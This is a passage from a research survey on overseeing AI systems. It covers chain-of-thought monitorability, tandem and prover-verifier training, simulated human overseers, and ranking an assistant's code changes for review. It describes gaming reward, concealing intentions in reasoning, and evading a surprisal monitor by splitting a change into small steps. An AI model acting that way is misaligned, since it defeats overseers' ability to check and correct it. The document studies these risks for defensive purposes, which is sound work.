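*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects reports from three developers, which show mixed trends. OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of its earlier models, and that Astra can complete many more tasks without a chain of thought. Google DeepMind also finds Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, but says its reasoning is still legible. The developers use different tests, so their results are hard to compare. *Monitorability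 as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can make reasoning easier to monitor, probably because the model settles into a narrower set of patterns.

### Taking turns with a weaker model

West and colleagues wanted a way to train for readable reasoning without having to define what readable means. They adapted the coin-flip chess game, in which a strong engine shares its moves with a Maia network. In tandem training, a strong language model (the senior) and a weaker one (the junior) write each answer together:

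1. Both models receive the problem and the answer so far, and each proposes the next piece of text.
2. At the start of each new word, a coin flip decides which model writes it.
3. When the answer is complete, a program checks the final result.
4. If the result is correct, training makes the senior more likely to write such an answer. The junior never changes.

Tandem training favours text that the junior can follow, as an invented example shows. Suppose the senior can solve a problem in private shorthand, which is right 90% of the time, or in plain steps, which are right 85% of the time. Ordinary training favours the shorthand. But suppose the junior has to continue the solution at three points, and at each point it goes wrong 20% of the time after shorthand and 2% of the time after plain steps. The pair then succeeds 0.90 × 0.80³ = 46% of the time with shorthand and 0.85 × 0.98³ = 80% of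 the time with plain steps, so tandem training favours the plain steps.

West and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of 8,792 school mathematics problems. The senior and junior were both versions of Llama-2-7b, a small model from 2023. The senior had extra training on GSM8K and solved 39% of the test problems. The junior, a general chat version, solved 24%. The senior had also learned a specialist notation from its training examples, which repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets, as in «14/2=7». The junior did not use it.

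Before tandem training, 99% of the senior's answers contained the notation, but within 20 updates to the senior, none did. By then, its accuracy without the junior had fallen to 33%, and it later settled at around 30%. When the researchers gave the senior the same kind of training on answers it wrote alone, 99% of its answers still contained the notation, so working with the junior removed it.

Accuracy also fell in that solo run, from 40% to 34%, which suggests that most of the loss came from the basic training method. The method ignored wrong answers, so the senior learned mainly from easier problems. In a second version, West and colleagues also trained the senior to avoid text that led to wrong answers, and gave less weight to the junior's words. Accuracy stayed at about 40%, and the notation still disappeared. They chose this version's settings using only the pair's accuracy, not the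 notation, which matters because developers usually won't know in advance which of a model's habits are confusing its partner.

The senior also adapted to larger differences. When the junior worked in German, French or Serbian, the senior stopped writing in English within 50 updates. With a junior that worked in Bulgarian, it took 80. When the two models started in different non-English languages, the senior wrote in English for a while before adopting the junior's language. Early joint answers mixed the two languages, and when this happened both models tended to fall back on English.

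These results are good evidence that a senior adapts to its partner, but weaker evidence that its reasoning became easier to understand. The notation only repeats the arithmetic, so most readers could skip it. The main experiments also reinforced every word of a successful answer, including the junior's, so the senior may have dropped the notation partly by copying the junior. The second version reduced this influence but did not remove it.

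### Competition mathematics

Jiao and colleagues removed it by training the senior only on the words it had written itself. They also used a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and harder material, about 40,000 competition problems. The senior and the junior began as identical copies and only the senior learned, so the gap between them developed during training.

For each problem, the pair wrote eight answers. Training then adjusted the senior to increase

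Σ A × log(probability of the word),

where the sum covers the senior's words. A is positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one. It equals the answer's reward (1 or 0) minus the average reward of the eight answers, divided by their standard deviation. If four of the eight are correct, A is about +1 for those four and −1 for the others. Ordinary training used the same rule, but the senior wrote every word. The two methods therefore differed only in who wrote the answers.

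The researchers used a coin flip at every word because switching models only at the ends of sentences would have let the senior keep control by writing sentences that never ended. Mathematical formulas can also run on for a long time without a new word, so the researchers added an extra coin flip after 32 pieces of text.

They tested the finished models on four sets of competition problems, first alone and then with the junior. In the joint test, the two models took turns writing one step of the reasoning, switching at every paragraph break. The scores below are pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct, averaged over the four sets. Handoff robustness is the joint score as a percentage of the solo score.

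| Training | Alone | With the junior | Handoff robustness | Junior's surprisal per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.56% | 52.40% | 94.3% | 0.186 bits |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 53.14% | 50.60% | 95.2% | 0.164 bits |
| Weak KL penalty | 55.24% | 52.09% | 94.3% | 0.189 bits |
| Strong KL penalty | 50.15% | 49.15% | 98.0% | 0.164 bits |
| Tandem | 54.85% | 54.74% | 99.8% | 0.170 bits |

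The tandem senior was about as good alone as the ordinary one, with a difference of 0.7 points and standard errors of about 2 points. When each worked with the junior, the tandem senior scored 2.3 points higher. A problem-by-problem comparison on three of the four sets gives a lead of 1.9 points, which would arise by chance about 1% of the time if the methods were equally good. The tandem senior also led, by a smaller margin, when the models switched at random paragraph breaks.

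These margins cover only variation from the choice of test problems. Jiao and colleagues do not estimate how much the results would vary if they repeated the training. Tandem training took 9.4 hours, compared with 7.8, because both models have to run throughout.

Handoff robustness has to be read together with the solo score. Before training, the senior and the junior are identical, so handing over does not lower the score and robustness is 100%. A senior that learns very little will stay close to 100%. The tandem result is notable because the senior improved as much as the ordinary one did, and its score still barely fell when the junior wrote half the steps.

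The improvement in predictability is less impressive. The junior's average surprisal was already low on the ordinary senior's text, at 0.186 bits, and was 8.6% lower on the tandem senior's, at 0.170 bits. This means that the junior gave a typical token (a word or part of one) a probability of about 89% instead of 88%. On AIME, where the junior's surprisal at the ordinary senior's text was highest, tandem training made no difference. Stopping ordinary training after 120 updates instead of 200, as in tandem training, made the text slightly more predictable than tandem training did, but with some loss of accuracy.

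The junior's surprisal also depends on how varied the senior's writing is, and the tandem senior's own predictions were less certain than the ordinary senior's. The junior's extra surprisal, beyond what the senior's own probabilities imply, fell from about 0.095 to 0.043 bits per token. This excess is a rough estimate of the KL divergence between the two models.

Most of the benefit came where one step of reasoning led to the next. Jiao and colleagues separated steps that make sense alone from steps that depend on earlier text, such as "So L=3 works." The junior's surprisal at the openings of standalone steps was about the same for both seniors, but at the openings of dependent steps it was about 0.1 bits per token lower for the tandem senior. The tandem senior also used more connecting phrases, such as "This gives", while the ordinary senior used more headings, bold labels and dividing lines.

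### Why a penalty for surprise did worse

The simplest way to keep a model predictable is to penalise it for outputs the junior would be unlikely to produce. In chess and Go, mildly favouring human moves made programs both stronger and better at predicting people. Jiao and colleagues tried the same idea by adding a KL penalty to ordinary training, with the same frozen junior as the reference.

The weak penalty had almost no effect. The strong one, 100 times larger, made the senior's text as predictable to the junior as early stopping did, but it lowered the solo score by 5.4 points. It also gave the lowest joint score in the table, which suggests that the senior was less useful to work with. The handoff robustness of 98.0% mostly reflects the low solo score, which left few points to lose in a handoff.

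A KL penalty discourages every departure from the junior's habits, including an unfamiliar step that is essential to the solution and easy to continue from. Tandem training discourages a departure only if the pair then tends to fail. Jiao and colleagues cite evidence that a small number of highly unusual word choices account for much of what models gain from reinforcement learning. If that is right, a KL penalty suppresses some of the most valuable choices along with the confusing ones.

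The comparison does not rule out a well-tuned penalty, because Jiao and colleagues tried only two strengths. One between them might keep most of the accuracy while improving predictability. But a senior trained with it would still have to match the tandem senior's score with the junior, which the penalty does not directly reward.

### Success without understanding

Jiao and colleagues caution that joint success does not prove that the junior understands the senior's reasoning. The senior keeps getting control back, so it can repair the junior's mistakes. The junior may also solve part of the problem on its own, or the two may divide the work. In each case the pair can reach the right answer even if the junior makes little use of what the senior wrote.

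In a stricter test, the stronger model hands over once and never regains control. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, used this in training. They cut the stronger model's reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through and gave it to a weaker model to finish. The stronger model received ten times as much reward for the weaker model's correct answer as for its own. The single handover prevents the stronger model from repairing mistakes, but the weaker model may still find the answer independently, and a long extract may already contain the answer.

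With Qwen models, the method slightly improved the stronger model's accuracy on a standard mathematics test, to 77.0% compared with 76.2% for ordinary training. With Llama models, accuracy was lower than with ordinary training, at 45.0% compared with 50.0%. The Llama model did become more consistent, scoring 63.4% compared with 59.8% when it answered each problem 64 times and the most common answer counted. Whether this training lowers accuracy therefore depends on the model and on how people use it.

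Lee and colleagues also tracked how well the weaker model could finish the stronger model's reasoning during training. Under ordinary training, the weaker model's success fell in the later stages while the stronger model's accuracy stayed level, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the decline.

Lee and colleagues' Qwen model was less accurate when trained with a Llama partner (74.0%) than with a Qwen partner of the same size (77.0%). Models from the same family share many habits, so some of the benefit may come from matching those habits and not from clearer reasoning. Similarly, the chess seniors' advantage with humanlike juniors did not carry over to a junior that made other kinds of mistakes. The senior and junior in Jiao and colleagues' experiment were even more closely matched, because the senior started training as a copy of the junior.

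None of these juniors is a person or a model of one. Jiao and colleagues would like to use juniors calibrated to particular levels of human skill, but no such models exist yet for general language tasks. A person may be able to continue a solution that a small model can't, or may lose track of a long one that a small model continues easily.

### Training solutions to be checked

Sometimes a person only needs to know whether a finished answer is right. For such cases, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write checkable solutions in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They call a correct solution checkable if it convinces a weaker model, the verifier, and no incorrect solution from an equally capable model can convince it. The second condition matters because a model trained only to be convincing could learn to present wrong answers persuasively.

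Training alternated between two stages. In the first, the verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the second, a stronger model, the prover, learned to play two roles. It received reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when playing the helpful prover, and with incorrect solutions when playing the sneaky prover. In each later round, the verifier also trained on solutions sampled from the earlier provers, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. Over several rounds, the sneaky prover took longer and longer to find mistakes the verifier would miss.

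The verifier had to be weaker than the prover, but not by too much. The method worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. When the two were the same size, the verifier did not become harder to fool and the solutions were hard to read, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict the verifier's mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues caution that the method might have worked in these cases with better settings.

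Unlike the tandem experiments, this one included people, paid contractors who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was correct. They did this well for solutions the prover wrote before the main training. When the prover was trained only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors became slower and less accurate. The helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge at the end of training as the original ones, and more of them were correct. A pilot study suggested that the sneaky prover's solutions also became harder for people to catch, although Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge flaws in its design. Still, the main result suggests that text that is easier for a small model to check can also be easier for people to check.

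The gain came with a loss of accuracy. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the test problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Part of it may arise because the prover had to find the answer and present it in checkable form in the same text, whereas people often solve a problem on scrap paper before they write out a clean proof.

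Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, trained one model only to solve problems and a second, the translator, to rewrite its solutions for a verifier. The solver alone was right 57.0% of the time, and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. In Kim and Lee's own version of the original game, where one model does both jobs, accuracy was 22.3%. That comparison may exaggerate the benefit of separating the jobs. The prover in the original game had no space to reason before it wrote its solution, and Kim and Lee name this as another possible cause of the lower accuracy. They did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

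Researchers tested tandem training and prover-verifier games on different models and problems, so the losses in accuracy are not directly comparable. Tandem training makes a partial solution easier for a partner to continue, but it does not train the senior against deliberately misleading text. A prover-verifier game does train the verifier on such text, but no model has to continue another's partial solution.

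Another drawback of using a translator is that it keeps the solver's answer but may justify it in a completely different way, so the translated solution doesn't record how the solver reached its answer. The translation is enough for checking whether the answer is right, but someone looking for signs that a model is hiding its intentions needs the original reasoning. A translator leaves that reasoning unchanged, however hard it is to read, whereas tandem training changes it directly. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training pressure on a chain of thought may encourage a model to conceal its intentions. The danger may be smaller with tandem training, because it rewards correct joint answers and does not penalise particular thoughts, but neither tandem experiment tested for it.

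## Predicting what a human overseer of an AI assistant can follow

An overseer is a person, or a weaker model used in a person's place, who has to judge a stronger system's work. Jiao and colleagues had no language model calibrated to human skill to use for tandem training. Chess has such models because the game provides several things that office and research work mostly lacks. Code review, in which a programmer approves or rejects changes to a program, illustrates the difference.

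| What a skill-matched predictor needs | Chess | Code review |
|---|---|---|
| A measure of skill | ratings, updated after every game | job titles and years of experience |
| Recorded decisions | over a billion online games in 2019 alone | accepted changes, with little trace of the alternatives |
| A short list of options | about 30 legal moves | no list |
| A judge of the best option | engines far stronger than any human | tests, which miss some faults |

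McIlroy-Young and colleagues chose chess partly for these reasons. Without a measure of skill, nobody can confirm that a model set to imitate a junior programmer behaves like one. *Playing Dumb* makes a similar point about natural language, where both a person's proficiency and the knowledge a task requires are hard to measure.

The lack of a list of options would be a problem even with perfect records. Unlike a chess move, the same code change can be written in many ways. If each of five lines has ten equally natural wordings, any exact version has a surprisal of 5 × log₂(10), or 16.6 bits. That is higher than the surprisal of Move 37, although no programmer would find the change strange. A predictor for code therefore has to group changes by what they do, and its designers have to decide which differences matter.

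### Telling a language model to act like a learner

The easiest substitute for a trained predictor is to tell a general language model whom to imitate. Balog and Bakken (2026) tried this in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, using reading tests that 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11 had taken. They told six models to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who might make mistakes. The pupils used for comparison got 69% of the questions right, while the models got 96% to 99%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash were further from the pupils than smaller models from the same companies.

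Balog and Bakken then limited the models' memory by having each model write down at most four facts from the text and answer the questions from those facts alone. This reduced the gap in average score from 27–30 percentage points to 3–13.

An overseer's predictor also has to identify which questions people find hard, and the memory limit helped much less with that. Question difficulty for one half of the pupils had a correlation of 0.90 with difficulty for the other half. The correlation between models and pupils was only 0.22 to 0.38 with the four-fact limit, and 0.29 to 0.46 when the models were given the question first and then picked two facts. Even the best of these results was only slightly above the 0.41 from random guessing, which was probably that high because true-or-false questions are easier to guess than questions with several boxes to tick.

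Balog and Bakken could match the pupils' average score exactly by changing correct answers to wrong ones at random, but the results barely correlated with the questions' real difficulty. A simulated overseer could likewise make the right number of mistakes without helping to predict where a real one would go wrong.

It works little better to ask models directly how hard a question is. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave exam questions and their correct answers to more than 20 models, and compared the models' difficulty estimates with real test results. The average rank correlation was 0.28, ranging from 0.41 for school mathematics to 0.13 for medical licensing questions. GPT-5 scored 0.34, behind the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44. The models agreed more with each other than with the students, so a second model's agreement is weak evidence that an estimate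 is right. The models' own wrong answers were an even poorer guide to which questions students found hard.

Training models on records of real people helps them predict what people will do, as it did in chess. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used about 2,000 online conversations between mathematics tutors and pupils. Small models trained on the pupils' messages chose the same kind of reply as the real pupil about 67% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for larger models that were instead prompted in four different ways. But when the real pupil made a mistake, the trained models made the same one only 7% to 8% of the time, and the prompted models at most 3%. Training did not improve predictions of whether the pupil would answer correctly.

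*StudentSim* (2026) calls the underlying difficulty a "competence paradox", in which a capable model's reasoning and helpfulness override the instruction to act as a partly informed learner. For example, novices often repeat an error because they can't diagnose it. In *BEAGLE* (2026), ordinary language models repeated the same type of error in only 7.8% of runs, while a simulator designed to prevent expert-like corrections did so in 86.2%. *BEAGLE* describes the second figure as realistic because it falls between the figures for the ordinary models and for a rule-based student that repeats errors mechanically, but that range is very wide.

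Some of this information can go into the prompt. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 produced realistic patterns of programming errors only after researchers described the common errors and how often they occur. Most workplaces lack the records needed to write such a description. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes specifying in advance which concepts and strategies the learner can use, so that the model doesn't take expert shortcuts or produce random noise.

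### A general model of human choices

The most ambitious attempt at a general predictor is Centaur, which is unrelated to the human-engine teams of the same name. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) converted 160 psychology experiments, with about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices, into text. They then fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B on this text to predict only the participants' responses.

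Centaur's average surprisal on participants left out of the training was about 0.63 bits per response, compared with 0.84 for the original Llama and 0.81 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Centaur beat these specialist models in all but one experiment. It also predicted people better than Llama did in logical reasoning, which was absent from Centaur's training data.

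Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person for a whole task. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a simple game. One of two options pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 turns the odds swap. A model that repeats the player's last choice predicts most turns correctly because players rarely switch, but it may never switch when it plays alone. Centaur predicted choices in this game better than Llama did but adapted less after the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the same option to the end. The choices it predicted came from a standard learning model, not people, but Centaur also missed human patterns in two other tasks.

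Binz and colleagues had reported more encouraging results when Centaur played alone, including in one of those tasks. But they had compared its total reward and tendency to explore with people's, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how often Centaur picked the better option as the turns ran out. A simulator that passes one of these tests can evidently still fail the other.

Computing surprisal only requires predicting the overseer's next action from what they have done so far. The continuation score estimates how well someone could carry on from a new position, so the simulator must act for many steps without correction. Centaur's results support using a simulator for surprisal much more than for the continuation score.

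Other critics question what Centaur has learned. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argue that it is fundamentally weak at understanding instructions. Science (2025) reported that sceptics complain it can recall too many digits and respond at superhuman speed. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) lists several papers suggesting that such models may rely on patterns in the sequence of choices without processing the task. It suggests using such models to estimate how much of people's behaviour in an experiment is predictable at all.

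*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) object that matching people's responses does not show that a model reaches them in a human way. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) adds that Centaur only completes a story about someone taking part in an experiment, and never takes part itself. These objections matter little for flagging unexpected actions, which requires only good predictions, but they matter more for judging whether a person would understand an action.

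An imperfect simulator can still be useful. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) had language models develop theories of how people choose between two products, using only choices simulated by Centaur. On ten experiments with real people, the two resulting theories had mean squared errors of 0.021 and 0.034, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for two classic theories. Theories developed from the human data had an error of 0.018. Strittmatter also co-wrote the critique *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*.

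Jagadish and colleagues explain that the simulator only had to be accurate enough to show which of two theories was better. By the same reasoning, a predictor that ranks an assistant's actions for review only has to get the order roughly right. But their task closely resembled Centaur's training data. They recommend switching to real participants when a task does not, and an assistant's most unusual work probably does not resemble anything in the records of human work.

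*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) applies the approach to understanding programs, a task closer to a reviewer's job than most laboratory tasks.

### A novice's moves without a novice's knowledge

A model that correctly predicts a novice's decisions may still work very differently from a novice. *Playing Dumb* examined this in Maia-2, which uses one network to predict chess moves at all ratings. The study collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a serious blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ratings, then tested whether the information needed to avoid the blunder disappears from the network when the rating is low.

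Researchers defined 172 chess concepts that a program can verify from the board, such as an attack on an insufficiently defended piece or a knight fork. For each concept they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the network's internal activity to predict whether the concept is present. Half of the test positions contained the concept, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, which barely changed with the rating. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate when tested at the lowest.

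The researchers next retrained only the network's last layer, which converts the internal activity into move probabilities. They did this separately for each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions.

| Change to Maia-2 | Best move found at ratings below 1200 |
|---|---|
| None | 14.4% |
| Random internal features amplified | 16.3% |
| Features linked to the concept amplified | 42.7% |
| Last layer retrained on the highest rating only | 80.0% |
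| Last layer retrained on all ratings | 82.8% |

The last layer only reweights the information it receives, so the information needed for the better moves must already have been in its input. However, each retrained layer handled only positions in which its own concept determined the best move, which gave the network a strong hint. A beginner told to look for a particular threat would also play better. Layers trained for other concepts did worse than the original layer at all but the lowest ratings. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the information was available than that the network could have used it without the hint. The concepts describe only the current board, so the experiment does not cover long-term plans.

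Maia-2 probably keeps information about threats even when it predicts novices who miss them, because the same network has to predict strong players, who notice them. Its training rewards accurate move probabilities and does not penalise knowledge that a novice would lack. One beginner may lose a knight because they never saw the attack, while another saw it but thought a counterattack was more urgent. The game record is the same for both, so a model can predict the move perfectly without reproducing either player's reasons.

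A simulated novice may therefore show which move a beginner would choose, but it is an unreliable test of an explanation, because the simulator may use knowledge that a beginner doesn't have. The same gap can lead evaluators to underestimate a system's abilities when it performs weakly in one setting. *Playing Dumb* does not show that general language models imitate novices in the same way. Probing Maia's original 1100 network, which never trained on strong players' games, would help show whether the gap comes from sharing one network across all levels.

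### Ranking an assistant's code changes

Suppose a good predictor of code reviewers existed. A coding assistant maintains an online shop and makes 1,000 changes in a month, and the reviewer has time to study 50 of them. For each change, the predictor estimates how likely the reviewer would have been to make one with the same effect.

| Change (invented) | Predicted probability | Surprisal | Result |
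|---|---|---|---|
| Renames a confusing variable | 0.50 | 1.0 bit | harmless |
| Retries a payment after a time-out | 0.30 | 1.7 bits | charges some customers twice |
| Replaces a 40-line loop with an unusual database query | 0.002 | 9.0 bits | correct and faster |
| Sends error reports to an outside address | 0.0005 | 11.0 bits | leaks customers' details |

The ranking correctly puts the error reports at the top of the list. The database query is a false alarm. The reviewer would not have thought of it, but can run the old and new versions on last year's orders and confirm that the results match. As with a surprising chess move, a low probability does not mean that the change is hard to understand or check.

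The payment change is harmful but looks ordinary. Many programmers would retry a request that timed out, without realising that the payment service may already have taken the money. The predictor rates the change as likely because this reviewer might well have made the same mistake. A more accurate predictor would not help, since it would predict the reviewer's errors more accurately too. In chess, an engine would mark a comparable move as a blunder, but nothing equivalent exists for most code.

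Suppose ten of the 1,000 changes are harmful, and six of those are among the 50 most surprising. A reviewer who read those 50 would find six harmful changes, while one who read 50 at random would find an average of 0.5. But 44 of the 50 would be false alarms, and four harmful changes would go unread. Checking ten of the remaining 950 at random would hardly help, because the sample would include one of those four only about 4% of the time. Ranking changes by possible damage as well as surprisal would be more useful. The payment change would then get attention because it involves customers' money.

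### Training against the predictor

A developer might also use the predictor during training, by penalising the assistant for surprising changes. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that best balances reward against a KL penalty. This policy, like the humanlike search in chess, starts from the predictor's probabilities and raises those of actions that earn more reward.

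The penalty can backfire by favouring mistakes the reviewer is likely to share, as the shop's payment code shows. A careful programmer would first check with the payment service whether the money had moved, but suppose the predictor gives that version a probability of only 0.02. If both versions pass the tests, they earn the same reward, so the trained assistant is 15 times as likely to write the version that charges customers twice, whether the penalty is strong or weak.

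Training also rewards the assistant for exploiting the predictor's errors. It might split one strange change into eight steps of 2 bits each. Each step would pass a limit of 4 bits per change, although the whole plan adds up to 16 bits. Scarlatos and colleagues warn of a similar problem when developers train simulated pupils on automatic scores. In their experiment, a second round of training that rewarded a high average score raised most of the scores, but the share of real pupils' mistakes that the models reproduced fell from 8.2% to 5.8% for one model and from 6.6% to 5.3% for another. Developers could check the assistant with a second predictor that wasn't used in training, but it might make the same errors.

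Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, identify a deeper weakness in limits of this kind. Staying close to a good imitation of a person does not guarantee staying close to the person. Suppose a trusted person never deletes backups, but a model trained to imitate that person gives deletion a 1% chance. The imitation is very close, since the KL divergence of the person's policy from the model's is only 0.015 bits. An assistant that deletes backups 1% of the time matches the model exactly, so its divergence from the model is zero. But its divergence from the person is infinite, because it does something the person never does.

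Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the person's behaviour, and gives shorter programs more weight. One program describes the person's usual behaviour. Another describes the same behaviour until some new event happens, and reward-maximising behaviour after that. Both fit the past data equally well, however much there is. If describing the switch takes an extra 20 bits, the second program keeps about a millionth as much weight as the first.

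An assistant can adopt that second policy with a total divergence of about 20 bits, no matter how long it then acts. Over a million actions, this averages 0.00002 bits per action. More training data helps very little, because new events that are simple to describe keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

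An experiment tested for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral. An assistant played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive, with a limit on its total divergence from Mixtral over the conversation. With a limit of about 29 bits, the assistant learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the start, and continued silence added little. With a limit of about 14 bits, the assistant stayed silent less consistently. A language model that compared the transcripts preferred the original Mixtral's teaching at least 84% of the time.

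The experiment supports part of the theory, since a simple, unhumanlike habit incurred little penalty. The theorem also assumes that the highest-reward behaviour is usually simple, which the experiment does not show, and no practical system reasons like the idealised imitator. Penalties of this kind worked well in chess and Diplomacy, but the reward there was the game's actual result, whereas Cohen and colleagues are concerned with cases where the reward only approximates what people want.

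One proposed alternative is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible explanation gives it. Suppose three plausible explanations of a reviewer's habits give one action probabilities of 70%, 50% and 90%, and the only other action 30%, 50% and 10%. The imitator gives the first action 50% and the second 10%, and asks for help the remaining 40% of the time. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, a limit based on this imitator is at least as strict as one based on the person. Nobody yet knows how to build it efficiently, and its caution could rule out useful actions that people would not have thought of.

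### Checking without following

An overseer can sometimes accept work that no one could have predicted or followed. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's AI model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Reading it at a line a minute for 2,000 hours a year would take about 140 years. The communities certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks.

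A predictor of human mathematicians would not have helped decide whether to accept the proof. If the computer confirms that a step follows from the earlier ones, it doesn't matter how surprising the step is. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, and they have to trust the checking software, but both tasks are far smaller than reading the proof. Understanding the proof is a separate aim, and a shorter proof is easier to understand. Michael Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), also confirmed a version with 76,000 lines, which would take the same reader about eight months to read.

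The same approach could have caught the payment error. If someone had written the requirement that no customer pays twice for one order, a computer could have rejected the assistant's change without anyone reading it. But a reviewer who did not think of double payments while reading the code might not have thought of them while writing the requirements either. A predictor set to the level of a more experienced engineer could suggest requirements the reviewer is likely to miss, if anyone had the records to train one.

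Much office and research work has no requirement precise enough for a computer to check. A recommendation to enter a market or pursue a line of research rests on judgement, like a quiet chess move that slightly improves a position. The overseer has to follow at least part of the reasoning, or trust the assistant based on its earlier results.
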